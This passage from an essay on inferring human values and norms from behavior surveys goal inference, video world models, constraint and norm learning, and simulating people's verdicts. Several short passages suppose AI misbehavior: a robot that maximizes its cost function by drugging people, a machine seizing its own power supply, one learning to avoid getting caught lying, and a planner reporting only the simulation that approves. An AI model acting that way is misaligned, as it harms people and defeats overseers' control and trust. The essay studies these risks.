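A machine might also acquire some of these assumptions by acting. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) describes a program that sets itself goals in a simulated environment and practices reaching them, without text, demonstrations or rewards. It then infers the goal from a single demonstration and pursues it.

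Practice helps because it shows how hard each goal is to reach. Wantlin and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding. Judged by the time she spends, she likes flights twice as much as weddings. Their method corrects for this by comparing the reward a demonstration collects under each possible goal with what other routes would collect:

probability of goal g ∝ prior(g) × exp(reward collected under g) / Z(g)

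Here Z(g) averages the exponential of the reward over all possible routes. Suppose a robot goes through a doorway and stops in a corner, and reaching its goal is worth 3 points. Every route goes through the doorway, so if the doorway is the goal, the average is e³ and the ratio is 1. Only one route in a hundred reaches the corner, so if the corner is the goal, the average is about 1.2 and the ratio is about 17. If the two goals were equally likely to begin with, the corner is now about 17 times as likely as the doorway to be the goal, although the robot reached both.

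Wantlin and colleagues prove that their method infers goals correctly if the demonstrator pursues a goal in the way the formula assumes. They tested it on simulated robots that imitated other trained programs, not people. In their main experiments, a goal was simply a state of the robot, such as its position. Before a four-legged robot could imitate jumping or running at a certain speed, they had to add height and velocity to what could count as a goal. The method could therefore work out which goal the demonstrator had, but only among the kinds of goal the researchers had defined.

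### Video world models

Work on systems that learn from video on a much larger scale has mostly focused on the first step, prediction. In 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. The researchers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. With this version, a robot arm could pick up objects and put them down in laboratories that did not appear in the training video.

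The researchers showed the robot a picture of the result they wanted. The program tried out movements in its world model and chose those whose predicted result was closest to the picture. So the system worked out only how to reach the goal, which a person had chosen.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, turns a written description into a world that people or programs can explore for a few minutes. Google DeepMind said that Genie 3 has no information about the goals of a program acting in it, and only simulates the results of the program's actions. It also said that interactions among several independent agents were still hard to model, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to simulate a town of 40,000.

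| System | What it learned from | What its developers tested it on | Did language enter its training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks on the infant benchmark | About 22,000 episodes of silent animation | Shapes moving around a grid | No |
| Goal inference through practice | Its own trial and error | Simulated robots imitating other programs | No |
| V-JEPA 2 | Internet video, then robot video | Recognizing and anticipating actions, and moving objects with a robot arm | Not for the robot arm, but another version used a language model to answer questions about video |
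| Genie 3 | Video | Generating worlds to explore | Yes, because users describe the worlds in words |

None of these tests measures what people would think of an outcome they have never experienced. Prediction may well keep improving quickly, so the case against this reply should not rest on the mistakes world models make today. Even with a perfect simulation of the split town, we would still need a way to evaluate it.

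### The part that decides what is good

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a complete machine that plans by searching. One module suggests a series of actions, a world model predicts their results, and a separate cost module rates how bad those results are. The machine then revises the actions until the predicted cost is low.

The cost module has two components. An *intrinsic cost*, which designers would fix in advance, measures the machine's immediate discomfort, somewhat like pain or hunger in an animal. A *critic* learns to predict how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. LeCun says the nature of the machine's behavior depends on the intrinsic cost. He suggests this cost could make the machine seek human company and praise, enjoy seeing people happy, and dislike seeing them in pain.

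Byrnes objects that these suggestions are only a few phrases long, and that nobody knows how to turn them into code that would make a machine care about people. He tries one natural way to do it, in which people watch footage from a robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict their scores, and the engineers freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

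A robot built like this might achieve a low cost by strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin, since they would be in no pain and would keep thanking it. Byrnes doesn't claim that a robot would do exactly this, but thinks something like it is fairly likely. In ordinary footage, happy and grateful people usually have lives that are going reasonably well, so the scores don't show which of these things the raters care about. A robot that searches for the lowest cost has a reason to make people happy and grateful without making their lives go well. The critic adds a second source of error, because it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike anything the robot has done.

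Byrnes also worries about the other drives on LeCun's list. A machine driven to avoid running out of energy has a reason to take control of its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it.

His version of the cost module would need no text, but it would rely heavily on explicit feedback, because people would rate the frames. This may not be what LeCun has in mind. If the designers wrote the cost by hand instead, they would decide what matters to people.

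*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests two changes to LeCun's design, whose world model is called H-JEPA. One is an "Altruism Controller", which would track how much concern for people and concern for power or resources usually contribute to the machine's plans. Over a whole day, for instance, making people happy should normally count for more than a full battery. If a plan departed from the usual pattern, the controller would make the machine reconsider it at a more general level. The other change gives the critic components that judge whether a plan meets the standards of ethics, psychology, science and other disciplines.

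The controller is another detector for unusual cases and has the same weaknesses as the others. It can recognize a plan that serves the machine's interests in an unusual way, but the heroin plan would score very well on concern for people, so the controller might not flag it. The added components are meant to deal with such plans. But *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* concedes that people disagree about these disciplines, and that it isn't clear whether a network could learn them from examples. A commenter objects that disagreement isn't the main difficulty. Even if Alice were the only person who mattered, and she knew exactly which plans met her standards, he still wouldn't know what code to write. A follow-up proposal answers this objection by training the machine on the outputs of a system built on a large language model, so the attempt to make the design more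 specific brought language back into it.

### Seeing Alice deceive Bob

Byrnes describes a further difficulty with learning values by watching, one he calls the *first-person problem*. Engineers might show a machine many videos of people deceiving each other and label every deception as bad. The machine could learn to recognize scenes like Alice deceiving Bob and rate them low, but that alone wouldn't make it averse to deceiving anyone itself.

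A machine that dislikes being deceptive will tend to be honest, but one that dislikes it when people are deceptive has a reason to take control of people to stop them. Byrnes would want someone to switch off the second machine before it could do that. He agrees that people often think too much about their own part in things, as when they argue over who gets the credit. But he would like early machines to mind causing harm more than they mind harm they have no part in, because this should make them hold back when in doubt.

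People somehow turn what they see others do into wishes about themselves. Someone whose friends all start wearing green lipstick may soon want to wear it too. Byrnes hopes that research on social instincts will explain how this works. Until then, engineers could let the machine act and then label its actions themselves. But some of the actions could be dangerous, and if engineers label a lie as bad after people discover it, the machine could learn either not to lie or not to get caught.

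A machine could try to avoid the problem by having no aversions of its own and doing what people would judge best. It would then refrain from deceiving Maria because she would object. This is a reasonable design, but it requires knowing how she would judge being deceived by a machine, and the videos show only how people react to other people. A wife may not mind when her husband accepts a dinner invitation for both of them. She might feel the same about an assistant that did it, or she might be furious. Footage of married couples is some evidence about k, but how much depends on whether she sees the assistant as someone who can act for her.

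### People who already live on a split day

A supporter of rich world models could reply that in a few places people already keep different hours from one another. Submarine crews sleep in shifts, so some of them are always awake. Some couples work opposite hours and see each other mainly at weekends. A model trained on data about all their lives would provide much more information about the split town than the town's own records could.

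This is probably the best evidence behavior can offer, and it would help most with the parts of the plan that resemble these lives. But submariners volunteer and go home after a few months. A couple on opposite hours still lives in a town where most people get up in the morning, so they can both go to the same wedding. An observer has to judge how closely such cases resemble a town that has split permanently, much as the BART researchers had to judge whether walking to a train was like walking to a bus.

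The supporter can go further and deny that a shared day has any value apart from its effects. The world model might predict that Maria would see her friends on three fewer evenings a month, hear more noise while she slept and never again join a crowd when the whole town was awake. Her past choices show roughly what the evenings and the noise are worth to her. Once the system subtracts these amounts from the $700 a month she gains in rent and time, there may be nothing else to weigh.

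That may be true, but her choices can't show it, because any further value she puts on a shared day cancels out of all of them. A better world model would predict the rest of her life in more detail but still wouldn't determine that value, unless it could also predict what she would say about the plan, which is a different proposal. To judge the plan now, the system has to assume that this value is small. The researchers in San Francisco assumed that their description of a walk to the train left out nothing important, and they predicted twelve times as many walkers as came.

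## Reading norms from behavior

The shared day cancels out of every choice between flats and jobs. But the town's records also show people keeping and enforcing norms, and those norms can extend to new cases. If people in the town never open each other's letters, we can guess how they would feel about a device that reads letters through the envelope, even if nobody there has seen one.

An observer who looks for rules also has less to learn. If there is a rule against acting in people's names without asking, Maria's assistant can follow it without knowing the exact value of k.

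### The shortcut across the lawn

Most rules are hard to see when people keep them, because someone who isn't stealing looks just like someone walking past a shop. *Constraint inference* finds rules by comparing what people do with what they would do if nothing were off limits. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that works like this:

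1. Start from a known goal, such as reaching a door quickly.
2. Use the noisy-choice formula to predict how often people would take each route if every route were open to them.
3. Find the prohibition that would rule out the most predicted behavior without ruling out anything people actually did.
4. Add that prohibition, predict again, and stop when another one would barely improve the fit.

Suppose people walk from a gate to an office door. Crossing the lawn takes 2 minutes, the paved path takes 4, and the way around the back takes 8. If each minute of walking lowers a route's value by 1 unit, the formula predicts that 88 percent will cross the lawn, 12 percent will take the path, and almost nobody will go around the back. We watch ten people, and all ten take the path. The chance that all ten would do this is less than one in a billion without any rule, but 83 percent with a rule against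 crossing the lawn. A rule against going around the back would hardly change the no-rule chance, since almost nobody would go that way.

So the method can find a rule only where people would otherwise be tempted to break it. Scobee and Sastry saw this in a simulation where agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The program found several of the prohibitions but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that agents heading right would almost never make even if it were allowed.

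The method also needs a limit on which rules it can consider. In the lawn example, a rule against everything except the path fits the ten walkers perfectly. If the program can combine prohibitions freely, the best fit always forbids whatever nobody did, which rules out every new option just because it is new. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one simple prohibition at a time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another solution, penalizing larger sets of prohibitions. Someone still has to decide how strict to be. With fewer than ten examples and a very low threshold for adding rules, Scobee and Sastry's program could fit the examples very well but got many of the rules wrong.

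They also tested the program on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first used walks through the empty space to learn how people move when nothing is in the way. From the later walks, the program correctly inferred that something was in the middle, though it also marked three squares where there was nothing.

The walks through the empty space serve as a baseline, but nobody has a similar record of the town without its norms. An observer therefore has to guess what people would do without norms, and a bad guess will lead the observer to infer rules that don't exist. If the observer thinks people want money above all, every evening they spend with friends will look like obedience to a rule against overtime.

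### Can't and mustn't

Later methods make fewer assumptions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's formula. Many programs of this type learn by trying out actions, so they may break the rule they are trying to learn. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid this in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their program learns from an expert's movements how a robot responds to its controls. It then generates similar paths that would have earned more reward and treats them as examples of what the unknown rule forbids. It also uses the fact that an expert who is doing as well as the rules allow can't make even a small improvement without breaking one. Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulated robot tasks, the program inferred the rules better than earlier methods that learn from recorded data,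 although its data included only safe behavior.

The inference holds only if the expert could have taken the better path. Scobee and Sastry use the word "constraint" both for what someone mustn't do and for what they can't do. In their example, a speed limit keeps a car below 100 kilometers an hour, and a weak engine limits its acceleration. The difference matters little for predicting what this car will do, but a lot for applying the same rules to a car with a better engine.

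Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that even an ideal learner of this kind generally doesn't recover the rule itself. Suppose a driver must not hit a tree. If her car turns slowly, she has to start turning well before she reaches it, so she also avoids every position from which she could no longer miss it. The learner infers that this whole area is off limits. In their simulations, the area nearly matched the true obstacle when the car was agile and was larger when the car was clumsy. A machine that can turn quickly would therefore be too cautious if it used rules learned from the driver of a clumsy car. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from drivers of many different cars and keeping only the area that all of them avoid.

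Office rules can have the same problem. A clerk who needs a day to check a contract never signs one on the day it arrives. The actual rule is against signing unchecked contracts, but an observer might infer a rule against signing on the same day. A machine that followed the inferred rule would wait until the next day for no reason, even if it could check the contract in a second.

### Twenty refusals

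Refusals can also provide evidence about k, which Maria's earlier choices could not. Suppose Maria shares a calendar with her colleagues. On 20 occasions she could have saved 2 more hours by accepting something in a colleague's name without asking, and each time she chose not to. The options now differ in c, so k no longer cancels, and the probability that she refuses on any one occasion is

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − k))

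| k | Chance of refusing once | Chance of refusing all 20 times | Value of the new 10-hour plan | Better than the familiar plan, worth 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0.002 | 7 | Yes |
| 5 | 95% | 0.38 | 5 | Yes |
| 12 | 99.995% | 0.999 | −2 | No |

The refusals make a k of 3 very unlikely. But a k of 12 explains them only about 2.6 times as well as a k of 5, and the two values lead to opposite verdicts on the 10-hour plan.

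If Maria's choices had no noise, even a thousand refusals would show only that k is at least 2, because 2 hours is the largest temptation she has faced. The rest of the evidence depends on the assumption that someone with a k of 3 would give in about a quarter of the time. One refusal of a larger temptation would be far more informative. For example, she would be about 53 times as likely to turn down 9 extra hours with a k of 12 as with a k of 5.

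The 20 refusals still change what one of the earlier programs does. The engineer who considered every k from 0 to 20 equally likely would now estimate k at about 12.7. The engineer whose exponential prior averaged 5 would estimate it at about 10.2, so that program would now reject the plan it used to accept. But a third engineer whose exponential prior averaged 1 would estimate it at about 5.5, and the program would still accept the plan. Refusals set a soft lower limit on k, and the prior determines how far above that limit the estimate is.

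### Rules that a whole group keeps

Maria's refusals might only reflect her own taste. If everyone in the office avoids the same thing even though they want different things, a shared rule becomes more likely. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a program that combines evidence from everyone it observes, on the assumption that they follow common rules while pursuing their own interests. It updates the probability of each possible rule just as Bayesian IRL updates the probability of each reward function.

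Suppose the program initially gives a 1 percent probability to a rule against taking apples from other people's land. Suppose also that a selfish agent would take such an apple half the time, and that people who follow the rule never would. Each time any member of the group walks past such an apple without taking it, the odds in favor of the rule double. After ten such walks, the probability is 91 percent.

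Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the program in a simulated world with apple trees and a river that slowly gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed up to five rules, such as one that required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30 percent polluted. A newcomer considered 68 possible rules and watched for 300 steps. With all five rules in force, it found 83 percent of the real rules on average. Programs that learn norms by trial and error can need millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the rules the newcomer inferred were real, and watching longer lowered this share. A quarter of the way through, 47 percent of the rules it had inferred were real, though it had found only 25 percent of the real rules.

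Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, since the program judged each rule separately. Others were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For instance, the newcomer concluded that nobody was allowed to move when more than 55 percent of the river was dirty. Nobody ever did, but only because the cleaners kept the river from getting that bad. A learner in the split town's case could make the same mistake. In ten years, nobody has run a school for children who get up at six in the evening, and the learner could take that as a rule against such schools when it happened because there were no such children.

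The newcomer also missed a real rule, that farmers were supposed to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners around to pay them, and often failed. The newcomer ended up giving this rule a probability of only about 40 percent.

Punishment and repair could help correct both kinds of mistake, though the experiment included neither. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that a punishment is evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to follow it. If a farmer fails to pay and brings twice as many apples the next day, he probably thinks he owes them. If someone opened an evening school and no one objected, that would count against a rule forbidding it. But reproaches can be hard to interpret. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) cites studies in which people rewarded and punished others for doing better or worse than expected. An angry look may therefore mean that someone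 broke a rule, or only that she is usually more considerate.

A learner's own conduct can also create rules. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents, the learners tried out possible rules, took each other's behavior as evidence, and eventually agreed on several. Many of these rules served no purpose. If machines followed a false rule they had inferred from people, other learners could mistake it for a real one.

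### What people leave intact

The state of a room can also be evidence of what people avoid. If a carpet on the direct route to a door is still pristine, people have probably been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built a program that lets a robot learn from such evidence without seeing anyone act. For each possible reward function, the program adds up the probabilities of everything a person might have done before the robot arrived that would have left the room as the robot finds it. It then picks the reward function with the highest total.

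They tested the program in small simulated rooms. In most of them, the robot's instructions told it to go to a door but left out something else Alice cared about.

| What the robot found | What it inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| A vase still intact near Alice's route | Alice minds broken vases | Went around the vase |
| A toy train still running | She minds a broken train but doesn't care where on the track it is | Stayed out of the train's way |
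| Two apples in a basket that was empty before | She wants apples in the basket | Picked more apples |
| One of two batteries gone, and the train still running | She wants the train to keep running | Put the other battery in the train |
| A vase still intact but far from her route | Almost nothing about vases | Broke the vase |

A simpler robot that avoided any change to the room's starting state did worse in some of these tests. In the second room it broke the train at once, because that kept the train in the same place. But it spared the distant vase, because it avoided changes whether or not it had reason to think Alice cared about them.

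The program failed with the distant vase because it knew where Alice had started, and from there she had never needed to avoid the vase. When Shah and colleagues removed the information about her starting point, the program considered histories in which the vase had been in her way, and it left the vase alone. It acted correctly because it treated Alice as having avoided the vase, though she had never come near it.

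The program also needed a description of how the room worked and which features might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced some of this information with learned models. Their program could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single moment of its behavior.

The split town's records could provide similar evidence if people had protected the shared day from a threat, for example if neighbors had kept stopping several factories from introducing night shifts. If nothing ever threatened the shared day, its survival shows no more than the survival of the distant vase.

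### Which rule was it?

Even an observer who is sure that people follow a rule may not be able to tell which rule it is. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this problem famous in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic says that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her earlier answers fit both rules. Even if she would have answered 125 all along, that doesn't settle what she should answer, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Christiano's table has the same limitation.

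Maria's 20 refusals also fit many rules. Her rule may forbid acting in anyone's name without asking, or it may allow this when it saves more than 5 hours. It may apply only to colleagues, or only to people and not to software. The refusal calculation relied on the assumption that c was the right feature, which made her conduct toward colleagues evidence about what an assistant could do to her.

One reply is to prefer simple rules. Simplicity is more useful here than it was for separating wants from mistakes, because an arbitrary exception at 5 hours makes a rule longer. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also argue that norms need a language-like structure, because otherwise people would struggle to combine them, argue about them or apply them to new cases. But which rule is simplest depends on the available concepts. "People may not sign for each other" is about as simple as "nobody may sign for anybody",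 and only the second clearly covers a machine. Kripke objects more fundamentally that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, while the skeptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule she meant.

We can also ask what a rule is for. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly excludes cars but may or may not exclude bicycles. If we know the rule's purpose, we can often decide. A quiet electric car should be allowed if the rule is meant only to prevent noise, but not if it is meant to keep children safe. But if every vehicle people kept out was both noisy and dangerous, their behavior fits both purposes, which is the same problem we had with night work.

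Still, some purposes are much more plausible than others. People presumably object to others acting in their name because they have to live with commitments they didn't choose. That reason applies to software as much as to a colleague, and it doesn't make 5 hours special. Most of us would therefore expect the rule to cover Maria's assistant, but we would be relying on what we know about commitments as well as on her refusals.

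Kripke's own answer, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, appeals to agreement. We say that someone is adding correctly when her answers match those the rest of us are inclined to give. This works well for sums because people almost always agree about them, even when the numbers are new, but people may not yet agree about a new moral case.

Contractualists look for agreement that people could reach. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems follow principles that people with different values would all endorse after fair deliberation. Since nobody can hold such a discussion before every decision, the systems would use less demanding approximations when time and computing power are short. The paper cites evidence that people do something similar when their decisions affect others.

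The cognitive scientist Sydney Levine and her colleagues found that some of people's judgments about exceptions to rules fit a *virtual bargain*, in which people imagine what everyone affected would agree to if they could discuss it. For example, it is normally wrong to break a neighbor's window, but if her kitchen is on fire and she is away, she would almost certainly want you to. In another study, people judged whether a fisherman could use a more powerful hook that would ruin the lake if many others used it too. They found it less acceptable when many others wanted to use the hook, even if nobody else did.

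A learner can use this to extend rules to new cases without treating every familiar rule as absolute. It works best when people's interests are obvious, as with the burning kitchen. For the 10-hour plan, the learner would have to predict whether Maria would agree to let the assistant accept invitations without asking, which depends on k. For the split town, it would have to predict what 40,000 people would accept after hearing each other's reasons.

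### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that norms should often replace an individual's preferences as the goal of an AI system. They accept that a system can learn and optimize a reward function for a narrow task, such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost. An assistant that helps someone in many areas of life for years is harder to design, because the person's preferences may be incomplete or may change without becoming better informed. People also adapt their preferences to what is available, so someone in an oppressive environment may stop wanting what she cannot have. Some of what people want is also unacceptable to others.

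Preferences also depend on norms in different ways. Maria's 20 refusals to answer for her colleagues don't show whether she is worried they would be angry or thinks it would be wrong. If she is only worried about their anger, she may be happy for software to answer for them in secret.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest that an assistant should follow standards appropriate to its role, including an ideal of what a good assistant does. This could settle Maria's case without an estimate of k. Good human assistants don't usually make commitments for their employers without authority, even to save time, so the software should ask. This is probably the strongest practical argument for learning norms, because a system can learn how people in a role behave from thousands of workplaces and then needs to know much less about each employer.

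The split town is harder because town planners have never had a norm for reorganizing everyone's sleep. A planner that followed the general norm of consulting people before changing their lives would not impose the plan, but that norm doesn't show whether the plan is good. Existing norms can also be unjust or pointless, and a planner that never questioned them would preserve them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems that can reason about norms, especially when questions are "increasingly far afield from past human experience". They suggest using formal logics of duty and argument, starting from judgments that people provide. People would mostly give these judgments in words, so this would add evidence beyond observed behavior.

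### Acts nobody could perform

Refraining from something is evidence of a rule only if the person could have done it. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but the controls are so difficult that even her best attempt spills most of the coffee. If the robot assumes that she could have moved the arm any way she liked, it infers that she wanted to spill the coffee.

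They prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates what people can do becomes certain of the wrong reward, while a robot that underestimates it learns nothing. They recommend underestimating, since a robot that has learned nothing at least remains uncertain. The proof assumes that people choose perfectly among the options they have.

A learner that followed this advice would have no evidence about many things only a powerful machine could do. For example, nobody has ever resisted the temptation to accept invitations in 40,000 people's names in the same second, though a rule that people learned from smaller cases might cover it.

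Shah and colleagues give a more extreme example. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but no one has ever had the chance to remove it. Because the oxygen isn't there by human choice, their program would not infer that anyone wants it. They say this matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable systems.

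## Predicting a person's response to a plan they have never seen

Nobody has ever had the chance to remove the oxygen from the air, so there is no record of people refusing to do it. We can still easily predict how they would respond to the proposal, because we know roughly how people think. Supporters of counterfactual reasoning want to evaluate every new plan this way. A learner that can model people well enough to predict what they do could also predict how they would respond if shown the plan, and could take that response as their verdict.

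Maria's choices between ordinary plans can't reveal k, how much she minds a plan that acts in her name. But a model of how she forms judgments has to explain much more, such as whom she trusts, what makes her angry, and what she compares a strange idea with. Models that got all this right might give similar values of k. That holds only if she would judge the new plan by the same process as the old ones. The record can make this plausible but can't establish it.

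### Instructions for the simulation

Suppose the planner has a perfect model of Maria and wants her verdict on the split town. Before the planner can run the model, someone has to choose which version of Maria to simulate, what to tell her, how long to let her reflect, and which of her responses to count, and each of these choices could change the verdict.

| Choice | A setting in which Maria is for the plan | A setting in which she is against it |
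|---|---|---|
| The person | Maria today, who lives alone | Maria in two years, when her sick mother lives in the other half |
| What to tell her | The effects on rents and travel times | The same effects, plus letters from couples who work opposite hours |
| How long she reflects | A week, in which she plans what to do with the money | Ten minutes, in which the idea just sounds mad |
| Which response counts | Her vote in a referendum | Whether she would put her own name down for the night half |

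With two settings for each choice, there are sixteen possible simulations. The model would predict her response correctly in all sixteen, but we would still have to decide which response was her verdict. A verdict requires her to understand the plan, so we can discard the ten-minute reactions. But she might understand the plan after either a week or a year of thought, and her vote and her signature both seem to express a judgment. Separating her mistakes from her wants would rule out more responses, but doing so requires normative assumptions.

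Whoever runs the simulations should also choose the settings before seeing any results. Otherwise a planner rewarded for approval could try all sixteen and report one in which she says yes.

Real people's responses can shift in the same way. In January 2006 Stockholm began a trial of charging drivers to enter the city center. About a third of residents supported the charge beforehand. In a referendum that September just over half voted to keep it, and within a few years about seven in ten were in favor, according to surveys reviewed by the transport economist Jonas Eliasson. A perfect simulation in 2005 would have predicted opposition if the simulated residents had only read a description of the charge, and support if they had also lived through the trial. Residents' views may have changed because they learned that traffic fell, or just because they got used to paying.

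### Tests on new experiments

Centaur is a language model built to predict human choices in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the records of 160 psychology experiments, written out in words. The records cover more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices.

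They scored each model by the probability it gave to people's actual choices. For new participants in familiar experiments, Centaur averaged about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama without the extra training and 57 percent for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. (These are geometric averages, converted from the paper's logarithmic scores.) The researchers then moved on to less familiar experiments.

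| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story, which had magic carpets in place of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The number of options, which was three instead of two or more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The subject, logical reasoning, which the extra training left out | 19% | 15% | No comparison |

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* also reports good results on six other kinds of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Still, a new story or a third option is a small change compared with the loss of a shared day. The extra training did not include the logic questions, but Llama's original training data presumably included many similar questions and discussions of them.

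Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's responses from the situation they face. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks it predicts best and removed the participants' instructions. In another version, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur did worse than with the real instructions, but it still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the earlier choices.

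It seems to rely partly on patterns in what a person has just done, such as a habit of repeating or switching. This is a sensible way to predict someone's fortieth choice between two slot machines, but it is much less useful for predicting Maria's first response to the split town, because that prediction would have to come mainly from the description of the plan.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model can also predict single choices well and still fail to produce a realistic series of them. In one of their tasks, one option pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, until the two swap halfway through. A program that always predicts "same again" will be right about most of a person's choices. But if it plays the game itself, it will never switch, while people switch after a few disappointments. Centaur was good at predicting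 the choices of a standard learning program that stood in for people. When Centaur played by itself, it switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all.

Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explores unfamiliar options much as people do. Namazova and colleagues found in their own test that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more turns left. They also gave it a card-sorting test from outside its extra training, in which the player has to discover a rule and notice when it changes. A model designed for that test did better than Centaur at both prediction and play. These results matter for simulating a week of reflection because each thought starts from the one before, so early errors could grow.

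*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system without any cognition could match people's outputs. This matters when a planner uses the model beyond the tasks on which researchers have tested it, because two systems that work differently can agree on all of those tasks and disagree on the next one.

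Centaur has worked well in a more modest role. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) used it to search for theories of how people choose between two products with up to five ratings each. In each of 25 rounds, a language model designed experiments to distinguish two rival theories, Centaur simulated the participants' choices, and a language model rewrote the theory that had done worse. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory's predictions of the share of people who would choose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for two classic theories.

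The task was close to Centaur's training, which included similar choices with yes-or-no ratings. Jagadish and colleagues expect accuracy to matter more as experiments move further from that training, and they recommend using real people for experiments far from it, which would clearly include the split town.

### Predicting without a language model

Since Centaur is built on a language model, its successes can't show what a learner could infer from behavior alone. Research on risky choice comes closer to showing this. In a 2018 competition, Ori Plonsky, Ido Erev and colleagues published people's choices between two gambles in 210 problems and invited others to predict the choices in 60 new ones. The winning program, BEAST-GB, combined a psychological theory of how people judge gambles with standard machine learning, and used no language model. Plonsky and colleagues later reported that it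 also predicted choices well in experiments outside its training data.

However, all the problems were about payoffs and odds, so the new ones combined familiar features in new ways. Even a change of participants can make predictions less accurate. In 2024 Tobias Thomas, Dominik Straub and colleagues found that networks trained on a large online collection of such choices had learned peculiarities of that collection. The online participants seem to have chosen more randomly than people in the laboratory.

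Predicting a person's opinions is closer to predicting their verdict on a plan. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. On a long-running national survey, the model's answers matched the person's 69 percent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81 percent of the time, so the model was about 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. It predicted their choices in economic games less accurately.

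The survey questions were new to the model in that the interviews hadn't simply covered the answers. But they concerned topics such as religion and public spending, on which many adults have had years to form an opinion. The model's predictions also drew on what these people had said in their own words, so the study is at least as much evidence for the value of language as for the value of simulation.

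*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ROTE, a method that can work from movements without speech. A language model writes many small programs that could explain what someone is doing, such as patrolling along a wall, and ROTE compares them using Bayesian inference. Suppose a player has six possible moves, and ROTE assumes that even the right program fails to predict a move 10 percent of the time, with the other five moves equally likely. If two programs start out equally probable, and one predicts 18 of 20 moves while the other predicts 12, the first becomes more than eight billion times as probable as the second.

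Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out ten set routines in a simple grid game. Given 20 moves, ROTE predicted the next five about as well as other people did. It was better than people at predicting some repetitive routines and worse at predicting some with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. To test whether ROTE's programs carried over to a new map, the researchers used scripted agents instead of people. ROTE was more accurate than the rival methods on the new map, but less accurate than it had been on the original.

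The split town would disrupt many of the routines such a program could learn. Suppose Maria takes the 8:10 a.m. bus to a job that starts at nine. The rules "take the 8:10 a.m. bus" and "leave fifty minutes before work" fit all her mornings equally well, but they predict different departure times once her job starts at nine in the evening. Neither rule predicts whether she would like the new hours.

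None of these studies asked people to judge a plan as unfamiliar as the split town. Even high average accuracy might not be enough for an optimizer. Suppose Maria would approve of only 10 plans in 1,000, and a simulator is right about 90 percent of the plans she would approve of and 90 percent of the rest. It would correctly predict approval for 9 of the 10 and wrongly predict it for 99 of the other 990. Maria would approve of only 9 of the 108 plans it predicted she would approve of, or one in twelve.

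### Separating values from the rest of thought

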